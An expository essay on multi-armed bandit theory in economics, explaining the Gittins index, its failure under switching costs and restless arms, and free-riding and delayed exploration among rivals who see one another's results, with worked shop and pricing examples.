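# Exploration among rivals who learn from one another: free-riding, herding and the limits of the Gittins index

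## What does the Gittins index tell a single explorer to do?

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs are partly unknown, and learns about an option only by using it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In economics the usual example is a firm deciding whether to try an untested product, price or technology. Trying it costs money now but yields information for later. When several firms face the same decision and can watch one another, each has some reason to let the others experiment first, and a large literature studies how much they experiment as a result. That literature builds on the theory of a single explorer, whose problem has an exact solution called the Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins.

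Suppose a shop has counter space for one product. The established product earns 1 per week, reliably. A new product is either good, in which case it earns 2 per week on average, or bad, in which case it earns nothing, and the owner thinks the two equally likely. Each product is an *arm*. The established one is a safe arm, with a known payoff, and the new one is a risky arm. The owner's *belief*, p, is the probability she currently gives to the risky arm being good, so here p = 1/2. She also discounts: a payoff one week away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1. (In continuous time a rate r does the same work, and a payoff at time t counts for e^(−rt).)

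If she is *myopic*, looking only at the coming week, the two products tie, since half of 2 is 1. But trying the new product also lets her learn whether it is good. If it is, she keeps it at 2 per week, and if it disappoints, she goes back to 1. Using a risky arm while its quality is still uncertain is called *exploration*. The chance to choose better later makes exploration more valuable, though it is hard to calculate by how much.

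### The index as a break-even payoff

Gittins's answer attaches a single number to each arm. Take an arm that pays R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on in successive periods of use, and let τ be a stopping time, meaning a rule for quitting that relies only on what has happened so far. ("Quit after three bad weeks in a row" is a stopping time; "quit the week before the first bad one" is not.) The index is

G = the largest value, over all stopping times τ ≥ 1, of E[R₀ + δR₁ + … + δ^(τ−1)R_(τ−1)] / E[1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)].

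The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to the moment of quitting, and the denominator is the expected discounted time up to that moment. So the index is the best average payoff per period that an explorer who is free to quit can expect from the arm.

The index also has a second reading, which Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, calls calibration. Suppose the explorer can choose between the risky arm and an arm that pays a known amount every period. The index is the known amount at which she doesn't care which arm she starts with. The comparison is simple because an explorer who moves to the known arm has no reason to return, since she learns nothing new about the risky arm while she is away. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, reduce the whole theory to comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one in this way.

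Suppose the shop's new product, if good, brings in large orders at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time, with an average payoff of g per unit of time. If the product is bad, it never brings in any, so the first order proves it good. Until then, the shop's belief that the product is good gradually weakens, because every week without an order is mild evidence that it is bad.

Now consider the following plan at belief p. Try the product for a very short interval dt, keep it forever if an order comes, and drop it otherwise. The expected payoff during the interval is pg·dt. An order arrives with probability pλ·dt, and from then on the product is worth g/r in discounted terms. Expected discounted reward is therefore pg·dt + pλ·dt·g/r, and expected discounted time is dt + pλ·dt/r. Divide the first by the second and write m for r/λ, the discount rate divided by the success rate:

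G(p) = (m + 1)gp / (m + p).

Quitting this soon is the right plan for computing the index, because the best stopping time is the first moment the arm's index drops below its starting value. Here that happens as soon as any time passes without an order.

With g = 2 and m = 1, the index at p = 1/2 is 4/3, while the myopic value is 1. The owner should therefore try the new product even if the established one earns 1.3. At p = 1/3 the index is 1, so if the established product earns 1, she keeps trying the new one until her belief falls to 1/3, her *cut-off*. A myopic owner would quit as soon as p fell below 1/2, when the new product begins to look worse than the old one.

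| Belief p | Myopic value gp | Index, m = 1 | Index, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 3/4 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.94 |

The last column is for an owner who is ten times as patient, or for a product that proves itself ten times as fast. Her cut-off against a safe payoff of 1 is only 1/12. The index falls toward the myopic value as m grows large, and rises toward g, the payoff of an arm already known to be good, as m goes to zero.

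*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) defines the learning component as the gap between an arm's index and its expected immediate reward. In the shop it equals gp(1 − p)/(m + p). It is zero when the owner is sure either way, because there is then nothing to learn.

Because of this component, the arm with the better record does not always have the higher index. Weber gives the example of two drugs with unknown success rates, each initially equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first drug has had two successes and three failures, and the second has had six successes and seven failures. The second has the higher estimated success rate (7/15, against 3/7), but at δ = 0.9 the first has a slightly higher index, because its shorter record leaves a greater chance that its true success rate is well above the estimate.

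Looking only one step ahead is no substitute for the index either. Scully and Terenin show this with Pandora's box, a search problem in which the explorer pays to open boxes and finally keeps one prize. Suppose she already holds a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If she could open only one, the first would be better, with an expected total of 11 against 10.6. But she can open the other if the one she tries is empty, so starting with the second box yields an expected 11.4 and starting with the first yields 11.3. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening it would just break even. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so an explorer who follows them correctly starts with the second.

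### Why the highest index is the best choice

Under the index theorem, which Gittins and Jones published in 1974, an explorer with any number of arms maximises her expected discounted payoff by always using the arm with the highest current index. An arm's index depends only on that arm and the discount factor, which greatly simplifies the problem. With ten arms that can each be in twenty states, a direct solution has to consider about ten trillion combinations of states, whereas the theorem requires only two hundred index values, one for each state of each arm. Weber repeats a story from the mathematician Peter Whittle about an eminent colleague who, when asked how he would react to news of a solution, replied that the problem could not be solved.

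Several quite different proofs exist, and *Four proofs of Gittins’ multiarmed bandit theorem* (Frostig and Weiss, 2016) presents four of them. The easiest to follow is in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992). The proof is based on a gambler who must pay a charge each time he plays an arm.

The fair charge for a single arm is the most the gambler would pay per play, given that he must play at least once and may quit whenever he likes afterwards. It equals the arm's index. If the arm's prospects worsen so much that he wants to stop, the casino lowers the charge just enough to keep him playing. It never raises the charge when prospects improve. The prevailing charge on an arm is therefore the lowest index the arm has had so far.

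If the explorer has several arms, each with its own prevailing charge, he cannot expect a profit, whatever order he plays them in. He would need to expect a profit on at least one arm, and the charges rule that out. His expected discounted rewards therefore never exceed the expected discounted charges he pays.

Each arm has a sequence of these charges that never increases, and the gambler decides only how to interleave the sequences. In Weber's example, one arm's charges are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other's are 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Early payments count for more, so the discounted total is greatest when the charges are paid in descending order: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Always playing the arm with the highest index produces this order.

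The gambler breaks even under the index rule because he never leaves an arm while its index is above the charge he is paying. His rewards therefore equal his charges, and those charges are as large as any rule can make them, so no other rule can earn more.

### What the theorem needs

Each step of the proof depends on an assumption about the arms. The explorer must use one arm at a time, so that the charges form a single queue. Arms she is not using must stay frozen. If an idle arm's state could change (such an arm is called *restless*), its sequence of charges would depend on when she played it, and she would no longer be shuffling fixed sequences. Seeing a rival's results violates this assumption, because the seller's belief about her own arm then changes while she is not using it. The arms must also be independent, so that a trial of one gives no information about another.

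Discounting has to be geometric, with the same factor δ from each period to the next. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) cites an earlier result by Berry and Fristedt that the theorem fails without geometric discounting. Finally, moving between arms must be free.

Banks and Sundaram took up this last condition, and remarked that it is hard to think of an economic decision in which changing course costs nothing. They proved that the index cannot in general be repaired by subtracting the cost of the move, even when the cost is the same for every arm and the index may take into account which arm is currently in use. The difficulty is that a higher cost of return should make the explorer more reluctant to leave an arm only if she might come back to it. Whether she might come back depends on the other arm, but an arm's index must be calculated without reference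 to other arms.

In their counterexample, an arm of type x pays x in its first period of use, then 1 forever with probability x and 0 forever otherwise. Let δ = 1/2 and let every switch cost 1/2. The explorer is using an arm with x = 3/17, and an arm with x = 27/50 is idle. Comparing each with arms of known payoff shows that the index would have to be 3/10 for the arm in use and 93/308, or about 0.302, for the idle one, so an index rule would have her switch. But switching at once is worth 0.580, and she can get about 0.592 by staying for one period and switching only if the first arm turns out to be worthless. The idle arm's index is too high because it includes the option of going back to a known payoff. She would never use that option here, because going back costs 0.5 and the first arm is worth only 0.35.

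Some fees still allow an optimal index. In Pandora's box, for example, the explorer pays once to open a box and can then return to it for free. For true switching costs, Asawa and Teneketzis later gave each arm two indices, one for continuing with it and one for switching to it. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*, these indices only partly characterise optimal policies. Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index*, point out that switching penalties make the arms restless in a simple way, and call the problem "famously intractable".

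### Rothschild's monopolist

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) introduced the bandit problem to the economics of pricing. Its monopolist does not know how demand responds to price. Each price she might post is an arm, and she learns what it earns only by charging it and seeing whether customers buy.

Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, reduce the problem to two customers who arrive one after the other. Each values the good at 1 with probability θ and at some lower amount v otherwise, and the seller does not know θ. A price of v always sells, so it reveals nothing about θ. A price of 1 sells only to a customer with the high valuation, so the seller can use the first customer's decision to estimate how likely the second is to pay 1. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely. If the seller considers only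 the current sale, she should charge 1 only if v is below 1/2. If she also considers the value of the information for the second sale, she should charge the first customer 1 for any v up to 5/9. Above 5/9 she charges v both times and learns nothing, even if θ is 0.9 and a price of 1 would have earned far more.

Rothschild's main result is of this kind, but for a seller with an infinite horizon. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount it in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller who chooses among finitely many prices and follows the optimal discounted policy may still never learn what demand is, even though that policy weighs the value of information correctly. Some later summaries make the result sound weaker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for instance, describes a myopic seller who gets stuck on a bad price, which also happens.

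The shop example shows why. With m = 1, the owner starts at p = 1/2 and quits at p = 1/3, when the odds that the product is good have halved. By Bayes' rule, this happens when a good product would have had a one-in-two chance of producing no order by then. So the owner drops half of all good products, and because she goes back to selling the old one, she never discovers the mistake. The owner in the last column of the table, who is ten times more patient, discards one good product in eleven. She could lower that figure by waiting longer, but beyond her cut-off the extra trials cost more than they bring in. The same thing happens with prices. If an unlucky run at the better price pushes its index below that of the worse one, the seller switches and learns nothing more about the better price.

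One might suspect that the problem comes from offering the seller only a few prices. McLennan showed in 1984 that it can survive when she may choose any price in a range. In his model she knows that one of two demand curves is the true one, and the curves cross. At the crossing price both predict the same sales, so a seller who charges it learns nothing. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a sale at price z is either 1.4 − 0.9z or 0.8 − 0.3z. Both equal one half at z = 1. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so 1 is wrong in either case. Yet a seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3 and maximises current revenue will charge exactly 1, see sales that fit both curves equally well, and charge 1 again forever. (These prices are not independent arms, since a sale at one is news about all the others, and the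 Gittins index does not solve this version.)

How much this should bother a seller is debatable. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) contains the natural objection that the optimal policy is best on average over all the markets a seller might have faced, but she faces only one. Harrison and colleagues found that two modified versions of the myopic policy keep the total expected loss, relative to a seller who knows demand, below a fixed bound however many customers arrive. But their seller does not discount future earnings. Rothschild's result still holds for a seller who does, because the earnings she gives up to make sure of demand can exceed what that knowledge is worth to her.

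### Adding other players

With more than one explorer, each explorer's best policy depends on what the others do. A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given everyone else's strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

Games that go on for a long time usually have many Nash equilibria, some of them sustained by elaborate threats to punish misbehaviour. Most work on exploration therefore uses a narrower notion, the *Markov perfect equilibrium*. Players' actions may depend only on the current state, and their strategies must be best responses from every state the game could reach. Keller and Rady's *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, for example, assumes that everyone sees all actions and payoffs, so the players share one belief, p, about the risky arm, and p is the state. Two histories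 that lead to the same p must lead to the same behaviour. A rival's idleness last month can therefore affect how a player treats that rival now only through its effect on p.

The usual benchmark for judging whether an equilibrium involves too little exploration is a *planner*, an imagined decision maker who chooses for all parties to maximise their total payoff. The lone shop owner's own cut-off of 1/3 is efficient by this standard if the total excludes her customers' payoffs, but including them can change the answer. In Loginova and Taylor's two-customer model, price experiments raise the seller's profit but lower total surplus, because customers lose more from the high trial price than the seller gains from the information.

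In many models in this literature, sellers are the explorers and the arms are products, prices or technologies. In others, a buyer is the explorer and the sellers are the arms. She does not know which of two sellers' goods suits her better, and she learns from each purchase. Unlike a slot machine, a seller sets a price and can cut it to make a trial worthwhile for the buyer.

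## Why does the index fail once rivals can see the results?

Suppose a second shop opens across the street, and its owner is considering the same new product. Each owner can see how the product sells in the other's shop, so the first owner can now learn about it without stocking it. Economists call it an *information spillover* when one party's exploration informs others who took no part in it.

With a second explorer, any of the index theorem's conditions may fail except those on discounting and switching costs. Which ones fail depends partly on who is deciding. An owner deciding for herself has an arm that changes while she isn't using it. A planner deciding for both shops may want to use two arms at once, and a trial of either arm gives information about the other. The theorem also assumes that nobody else is choosing a response to what the explorer does, a condition so basic that statements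 of the theorem usually omit it.

### An idle arm that changes

Suppose that trying the product costs 1 per period. A good product brings in 4 in half of all periods and nothing in the others, while a bad one never brings in anything. The first owner believes the product is good with probability 0.2. If her rival tries it and it sells, both owners know that it is good. If it doesn't sell, her belief falls to 1/9 by Bayes' rule. Either way, her arm has changed state while idle, so it is restless. Her expected belief after the trial is still 0.2, because it rises to 1 with probability 0.1 and falls to 1/9 with probability 0.9, but she can act on the result without paying for the trial.

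Peter Whittle proposed an index for restless arms in 1988, and *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the large literature that followed. The Whittle index of an arm is the subsidy, paid for each period the explorer leaves the arm alone, at which she would be equally happy to use the arm or rest it. If idle arms never change, it equals the Gittins index. The definition makes sense only if raising the subsidy never turns resting from the right choice into the wrong one. Whittle called this property indexability and remarked that he knew of no simple condition that guaranteed it.

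For an explorer with one indexable restless arm and one safe arm, comparing the Whittle index with the safe payoff gives the right answer. With several restless arms, the index is only a rule of thumb. Whittle wanted to run a fixed number of projects out of a larger pool in every period. He first solved an easier problem, in which the explorer has to run that number only on average. The same subsidy then applies to every project, and she can consider each one separately. For the original problem, he proposed running the projects with the highest indices. He knew this would not generally be optimal, but conjectured that the loss per project would vanish as the pool grew. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved that the two problems yield the same reward per project in that limit. According to Niño-Mora, Whittle's rule achieves that reward in the limit only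 under an extra stability condition. Two shops with one new product are far from the large pool these results assume.

Restless arms in general probably have no rule as simple as Gittins's. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, studied arms that move among finitely many states. The arm in use follows one transition rule and the idle arms follow another, every arm can add to the cost, and the explorer wants the lowest long-run average cost. The classical bandit is the special case in which idle arms stay put and cost nothing. They proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists expect such problems to have no fast solution, and regard PSPACE-hardness as stronger evidence of difficulty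 than NP-hardness. The problem is PSPACE-hard even without randomness, when every transition is deterministic. The 1999 journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, describes the restless bandit problem as "complete for polynomial space".

The theorem concerns only the worst cases in a very broad class, and some restless arms still have an index of Gittins's form. Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, consider an arm that improves with use and deteriorates with neglect, such as schoolwork for a student who has fallen behind. An explorer already has a reason to try the uncertain arm early, because information is worth more the sooner it comes, and here delay also makes the arm worse. She therefore tries it first, never returns after leaving it, and can decide when to leave it using an index that formally coincides with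 Gittins's. A rival's results have the opposite effect, because she can gain by waiting for them and they may lead her to return to an arm she had left.

### What the planner faces

A planner in charge of both shops has no restless arms, since every result comes from a trial he ordered. But he can order two trials at once, which the index theorem does not allow, and his arms are correlated if both shops are testing the same product. Without some such link, the owners would have nothing to learn from each other. The same link gives each owner a restless arm when the shops are run separately, because his rival's results change what he knows about the product.

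Francetich (2018), in *Efficient multi-agent experimentation and multi-choice bandits*, imagines a treasure ship that sank near two islands. The treasure is on one of them, and an explorer can send an expedition to either or both. This is mathematically the same as a planner's problem with two explorers, exactly one of whom has a good arm. Every failure at one island raises the probability that the treasure is on the other, even if nobody is searching there.

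Suppose the good project yields two discoveries a year on average, each worth 1, each project costs 1 a year to run, and the discount rate r is 0.1. Under Francetich's formula, the explorer works on the more promising project alone as long as its probability of being the good one is above about 0.66. If it produces nothing and the probability falls to that level, she starts the other project as well. From then on, a lack of discoveries gives her no evidence about which project is the good one, so she runs both until the first discovery shows which one it is. No pair of numbers calculated separately for the two projects would lead her to this policy.

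An explorer who runs k experiments at a time can sometimes still choose them by their Gittins indices. Bergemann and Välimäki showed this in *Stationary Multi Choice Bandit Problems* (2001) for a stationary setting with an unlimited supply of arms that all look alike at the start. Francetich notes that the solution fails with finitely many arms. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) relaxes the independence condition, allowing the arms' payoffs to be related as long as the information they generate satisfies a weaker, conditional form of independence. But that proof still requires arms to stay unchanged while idle.

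A rival may also change an arm's payoff. If both shops stock the product, they may have to split the customers. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which players who collide on the same option earn nothing. The effect can also be positive. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe a model by Bonatti and Hörner in which partners work separately on a joint project. The first breakthrough benefits all of them equally, but each bears the burden of his own effort. In models like these an arm has no index of its own, because its payoffs depend on what other people are doing at the time.

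### Two owners who take turns

The index rule for a lone explorer can stop being a best response even if a rival affects nothing but information. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the two-armed bandit to many players and pointed out that information then becomes a public good. Each player is tempted to *free-ride*, or explore less because others' exploration will provide the information.

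The effect is easiest to calculate in a model from *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025). Two players test the same risky arm. In each period player 1 chooses first and player 2 second, and payoffs are discounted by a factor of δ per period. The paper is mainly about hidden results, but it begins with a benchmark in which all results are public, as they are for the two shops. We set δ = 0.9 and measure payoffs relative to the established product, so the safe arm pays 0 and a good product earns 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1 per period on average.

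A lone owner should stop when one last trial would only break even. At belief p, a trial costs 1 and brings in 4 with probability p/2. If it succeeds, she goes on to earn an average of 1 in every later period. Renault and colleagues state values as averages per period, which means multiplying discounted totals by 1 − δ. The break-even condition is

0.1 × (2p − 1) + 0.9 × p/2 = 0,

which gives a cut-off of about 0.154. For a cost c, an average profit g from a good arm and a success probability q when the arm is good, the general formula is

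cut-off = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ(1 − q))].

At a belief of 0.2, the lone owner should therefore try the product. The trial is worth 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the trial fails, her belief falls to 1/9 and she gives up.

Now suppose player 2 follows this rule and player 1 moves first. If player 1 tries the product, she gets 0.03 as before. If she waits, the belief is still 0.2 when player 2's turn comes, so he tries it. She sees the result before her next turn and starts selling the product if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. She learns the same thing she would have learned from her own trial, in time for the same decision, and avoids the cost of the trial.

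But player 2 can reason in the same way. If both always wait, both get 0, and either would gain by trying the product.

| What happens at a belief of 0.2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 tries at once | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| Player 1 waits, player 2 tries | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Both wait once, then player 1 tries | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| Both wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Each tries with probability 1/21 per turn | 0.030 | 0.033 |

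(Each payoff is discounted to that player's own first turn.)

The last row is the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, the one in which both players use the same strategy. Neither can be certain to try the product, because the other would then wait, and neither can be certain to wait. So each must randomise, and a player will do that only if trying and waiting are worth the same. Let x be the probability that the rival tries on his turn. If he does, waiting is worth 0.09. If he doesn't, player 1 is back where she started one period later, and that is worth 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. Hence

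0.03 = 0.09x + 0.027(1 − x),

and x = 1/21. On average twenty turns, or ten periods, go by before anyone tries a product that a lone owner would have tried immediately. Player 1 ends up no better off than if she had no rival.

There are lopsided equilibria too. If player 1 always tries at 0.2 and player 2 never does, neither can gain by changing strategy. The same is true with the roles reversed, and each player would rather be the one who waits.

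The equilibria differ in who explores and when. But Renault and colleagues find that if the product is bad, the two players together make exactly as many trials in every Nash equilibrium as a lone owner would, which is one in this example. A second trial would take place at a belief of 1/9. If it failed, the belief would drop to 0.059, and below 0.091 nobody would explore whatever the other player did. The second trial would therefore be the last, so the player who made it could not count on learning anything from later ones and would lose about 0.028. An equilibrium without any trial is also impossible, because a player who expected none would gain 0.03 by making one. In an earlier paper with the same title, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack found that exploration still stops at the lone explorer's threshold if the players can coordinate through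 a mediator.

A planner would want the second trial. The players alternate and test the same product, so the planner faces the same problem as a single explorer who moves twice as often, with a discount factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, between moves. The formula then gives a cut-off of about 0.089, so the planner continues at 1/9 and stops after the second failure. The player who makes the second trial loses 0.028, but the other player gains 0.056.

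Most of the loss in the symmetric equilibrium comes from delay, though. With player 2's payoff discounted by the half period before his first turn, the planner's total is about 0.146. A single immediate trial yields 0.125, and the symmetric equilibrium yields 0.062. Two owners who both naively followed the rule for a lone owner would make that single trial immediately and together earn about twice as much as two who each played a best response.

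### An index that depends on the rival

Calculating the index also shows the problem. For a lone owner at 0.2, the best plan is to try once and quit after a failure. Its expected discounted reward is −0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.3 and its expected discounted time is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. The Gittins index is therefore 0.3/1.9, or about 0.158. This is above the safe payoff of 0, so she tries the product.

If she is sure that her rival will try the arm when she waits, the arm is restless and the Whittle index applies. She will learn the same thing whether she uses the arm or rests it, so the choices differ only in the expected loss of 0.6 this period from using it. The subsidy for waiting that would make her indifferent is therefore −0.6, which is a fine of 0.6. This index is just the arm's myopic value. It no longer includes anything for information, because she will get the information anyway.

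If the rival tries with a probability between 0 and 1, the index lies between these two figures. At a probability of 1/21 it is exactly 0, the safe payoff, which restates the equilibrium condition. So the same product at the same belief can have an index of 0.158, 0 or −0.6, depending on the rival's plan. His plan depends on the index of his own arm, which depends on her plan. Because of this circularity, we can't value each arm before choosing, as Gittins's method requires.

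Scully and Terenin argue that comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one often remains a good guide in problems too hard to solve exactly. That may well be true for a single decision maker. The comparison still makes sense for a decision maker with rivals, but she has to predict their behaviour before she can make it.

A lone owner explores when the belief is above a cut-off and stops when it is below. In the example, two rivals cannot both use the lone owner's cut-off. When the belief is between 0.154 and about 0.267, one more failure would end exploration, and a player who expects the other to make that trial prefers to wait. Any run of failures passes through this range before exploration stops. Cripps, Keller and Rady found in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* that their continuous-time game has no equilibrium in which all players use simple cut-offs.

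The best response can be even stranger if a bad arm reveals itself through damaging breakdowns, so that a period without one is good news. Hörner and Skrzypacz work out what a player should do if everyone else follows the rule that is best for a lone player. When she thinks the risky arm is very unlikely to be good, she should use the safe one. As her belief rises to just below the others' cut-off, she should explore, because a little good news would start them exploring again. Just above the cut-off she should switch back to the safe arm and let them explore. At high beliefs she should return to the risky arm, which is then worth using for its own payoff.

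### Where the index survives

The Gittins index rule is still correct for an owner if she cannot see her rivals' results or infer them from what they do, her payoffs do not depend on their choices, and her own arms are independent of one another. Hiding the results is not enough if choices remain visible, since a rival who keeps stocking a product has probably sold some. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved that a form of index rule remains optimal when results are hidden but choices are visible, if giving up the risky arm is irreversible.

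The index also works for a single buyer who is trying out several sellers' goods at fixed prices, provided that the goods' qualities are independent. Each good is then an arm whose payoff is its value to her minus its price. A fixed price takes the same amount off every payoff, so it lowers the arm's index by that amount. For example, a good with an index of 1.33 before its price is subtracted has an index of 0.83 if it costs 0.5. The buyer should choose the good with the highest index after subtracting the price, and the goods she isn't buying stay the same. But a seller who has just lost a customer has a reason to cut his price. If he does, his good becomes more attractive while she isn't buying it, so the arm is restless again.

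## How much exploration is lost when every result is public?

The two owners who took turns had a single trial to share, but Cripps, Keller and Rady's model allows any number of players and a long run of trials. Much of the later literature builds on it. Their examples are health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug, and oil companies that can drill at an untested site or stay at an old one. Each player sees the others' results, and one success anywhere settles the question for all of them.

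### The model

At every moment, each of N players divides one unit of effort, such as a shop's counter space, between a safe arm and a risky arm. The safe arm pays s per unit of time. The risky arm works like the lone shop's new product. If it is good, orders arrive at rate λ and it earns g per unit of time on average, which is more than s. If it is bad, it earns nothing. Its quality is the same for everyone. A shop that gives a good product a third of its space gets, on average, a third of the orders it would get with all of its space.

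All choices and orders are public, so all players share the same belief p, and after the first order anywhere they all sell only the new product. We only need to work out what they do while no order has arrived.

Let K be the total effort that all the players together devote to the risky arm. Over a short interval dt, a good product brings in no order with probability 1 − Kλ·dt, while a bad one is certain to bring in none. By Bayes' rule, the belief then changes by

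dp = −Kλp(1 − p)·dt.

The belief p falls twice as fast with two shops exploring as with one, but the total effort needed to move it from one level to another is the same. That effort is ln(old odds / new odds)/λ, where the odds are p/(1 − p). We can therefore measure the amount of exploration, which depends only on the belief at which everyone gives up, separately from its speed, which is K.

### Where a planner would stop

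Suppose the belief has fallen so low that the planner is about to stop, and consider one last bit of exploration in one shop. It costs s − gp per unit of time, the safe payoff given up minus the expected earnings from the new product. It succeeds at rate pλ, and a success is worth (g − s)/r to every one of the N players, since each can switch to the better product forever. Writing m for r/λ as before, the planner breaks even when

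s − gp = pN(g − s)/m.

Solving for p gives the planner's cut-off:

cut-off = ms / [(m + N)(g − s) + ms].

A higher safe payoff s raises the cut-off because players give up more with each trial. A larger gap g − s lowers the cut-off because a success is worth more. A smaller m also lowers it, as it did for the lone owner. The cut-off depends on N only because N players benefit from a success.

Setting N = 1 gives the lone owner's cut-off, where the Gittins index equals the safe payoff. Dividing m by N in the lone owner's formula gives the planner's cut-off, so a planner with ten shops stops where a lone owner would if she were ten times as patient.

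With the numbers used earlier for the lone shop (s = 1, g = 2 and m = 1), the planner's cut-off is 1/(N + 2). This is 1/3 for a lone owner, 1/4 for two shops and 1/12 for ten.

Rivals will not explore that far on their own. If two shops hold a belief of 0.3 and all exploration is about to end, a little more exploration costs the shop that does it 0.4 per unit of time. The chance of a success is worth 0.3 to that shop and another 0.3 to its neighbour. The planner would continue because the combined benefit of 0.6 exceeds the cost, but neither owner would do so for her own 0.3. Cripps and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium is efficient, whatever the number of players.

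### When all the players behave alike

The game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In it, shops give up on the product at a belief of 1/3, the same cut-off a lone owner uses, regardless of the number of shops N.

If they all start at p = 1/2 and the product is good, they therefore abandon it with probability 1/2, just as the lone owner does. A planner would abandon it with probability 1/3 if he had two shops and 1/11 if he had ten. These probabilities are high because m = 1 describes a very impatient owner. If the owners and the planner were ten times as patient, the probabilities would fall to 1/11 in equilibrium, 1/21 for the planner with two shops and 1/101 for the planner with ten.

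Above 1/3, the owners explore, but just above this cut-off each puts only part of her effort into it. They face the same problem as the two owners who took turns, except that each divides her effort instead of randomising. She will do that only if she gains exactly as much from exploring as she gives up.

Let u(p) be an owner's expected payoff, stated as an average per unit of time. A success would lift it from u to g, while a spell without one lets it slide down as the belief falls. In the example, exploration is worth its cost when

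p[2 − u − (1 − p)u′] = 1 − 2p,

where u′ is the slope of u. N does not appear in this equation. Nor does it affect the starting point, since u must leave the safe payoff of 1 smoothly at p = 1/3. The solution is

u(p) = 1 + (3p − 1) − (1 − p)·ln[2p/(1 − p)].

At p = 0.4 this comes to 1.027. An indifferent owner would earn the same if she did no exploring, and her whole gain of 0.027 over the safe payoff would then come from the others' exploration. One other shop exploring full-time would be worth 0.2 to her at this belief, the same as its cost. Between them, the others must therefore be supplying 0.027/0.2, or about 14%, of one shop's full-time effort.

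With two shops, each devotes about 14% of its effort to the new product at a belief where the planner would have both devote all of it. With ten shops, any nine of them together supply that 14%, so each devotes about 1.5%. Total effort at this belief is 27% of one shop's capacity with two shops and 15% with ten, compared with 100% for a lone owner.

Exploration slows further as the belief falls, and Hörner and Skrzypacz note that the players keep approaching the cut-off but never reach it. Suppose a good product takes a month on average to get its first order in one shop. If no order comes, a lone owner's belief falls from 0.5 to 0.36 in about 17 days. Two owners in the symmetric equilibrium take about 70 days to reach 0.36, even though they have twice the counter space.

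### Too little, or too slow?

Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, call this a double inefficiency because the players stop too early and explore too little before they stop. We can use the formulas to calculate how much each problem lowers the average payoff. The table gives the average payoff per shop, starting from p = 1/2. The third row is an intermediate case where everyone explores at full effort, as the planner would, but stops when p falls to 1/3.

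| Arrangement | Two shops | Ten shops |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner sees only her own results | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 1.147 | 1.153 |
| Full effort down to 1/3, then none | 1.177 | 1.233 |
| Planner | 1.192 | 1.358 |

With two shops, about two thirds of the gap between the equilibrium and the planner's solution comes from exploring too slowly, which agrees with the earlier example, where delay was the main loss. With ten shops, the gap is more than four times as large, and about 60% of it comes from stopping too early. Searching longer is worthwhile when more shops would benefit from a success, but shops in equilibrium don't take this into account.

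In this model, an owner's equilibrium payoff is never lower with rivals than without them, because she can always ignore them and do what she would have done alone. But the benefit hardly grows with the number of rivals. Going from two shops to ten adds 0.006 to each owner's payoff in the symmetric equilibrium, whereas under a planner it would add 0.165.

### Taking turns

Owners do better if they stop dividing their effort and each uses only one arm at a time. Cripps and colleagues build equilibria of this kind by working backwards from the end. If each owner changes arms only a finite number of times, someone must be the last to explore. Nobody will take over from her, so she faces a lone owner's problem and quits at 1/3. The total amount of exploration is again the same as a single owner's.

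At beliefs just above 1/3, the last explorer, player 1, explores alone while player 2 watches. Anything he earns above the safe payoff comes from her exploration, so this gain is the value to him of one shop's exploration. At higher beliefs, the gain is larger and the cost of exploring is smaller. In the two-shop example, both equal 0.127 at a belief of 0.436. Above that belief, he wants to explore even if she does too.

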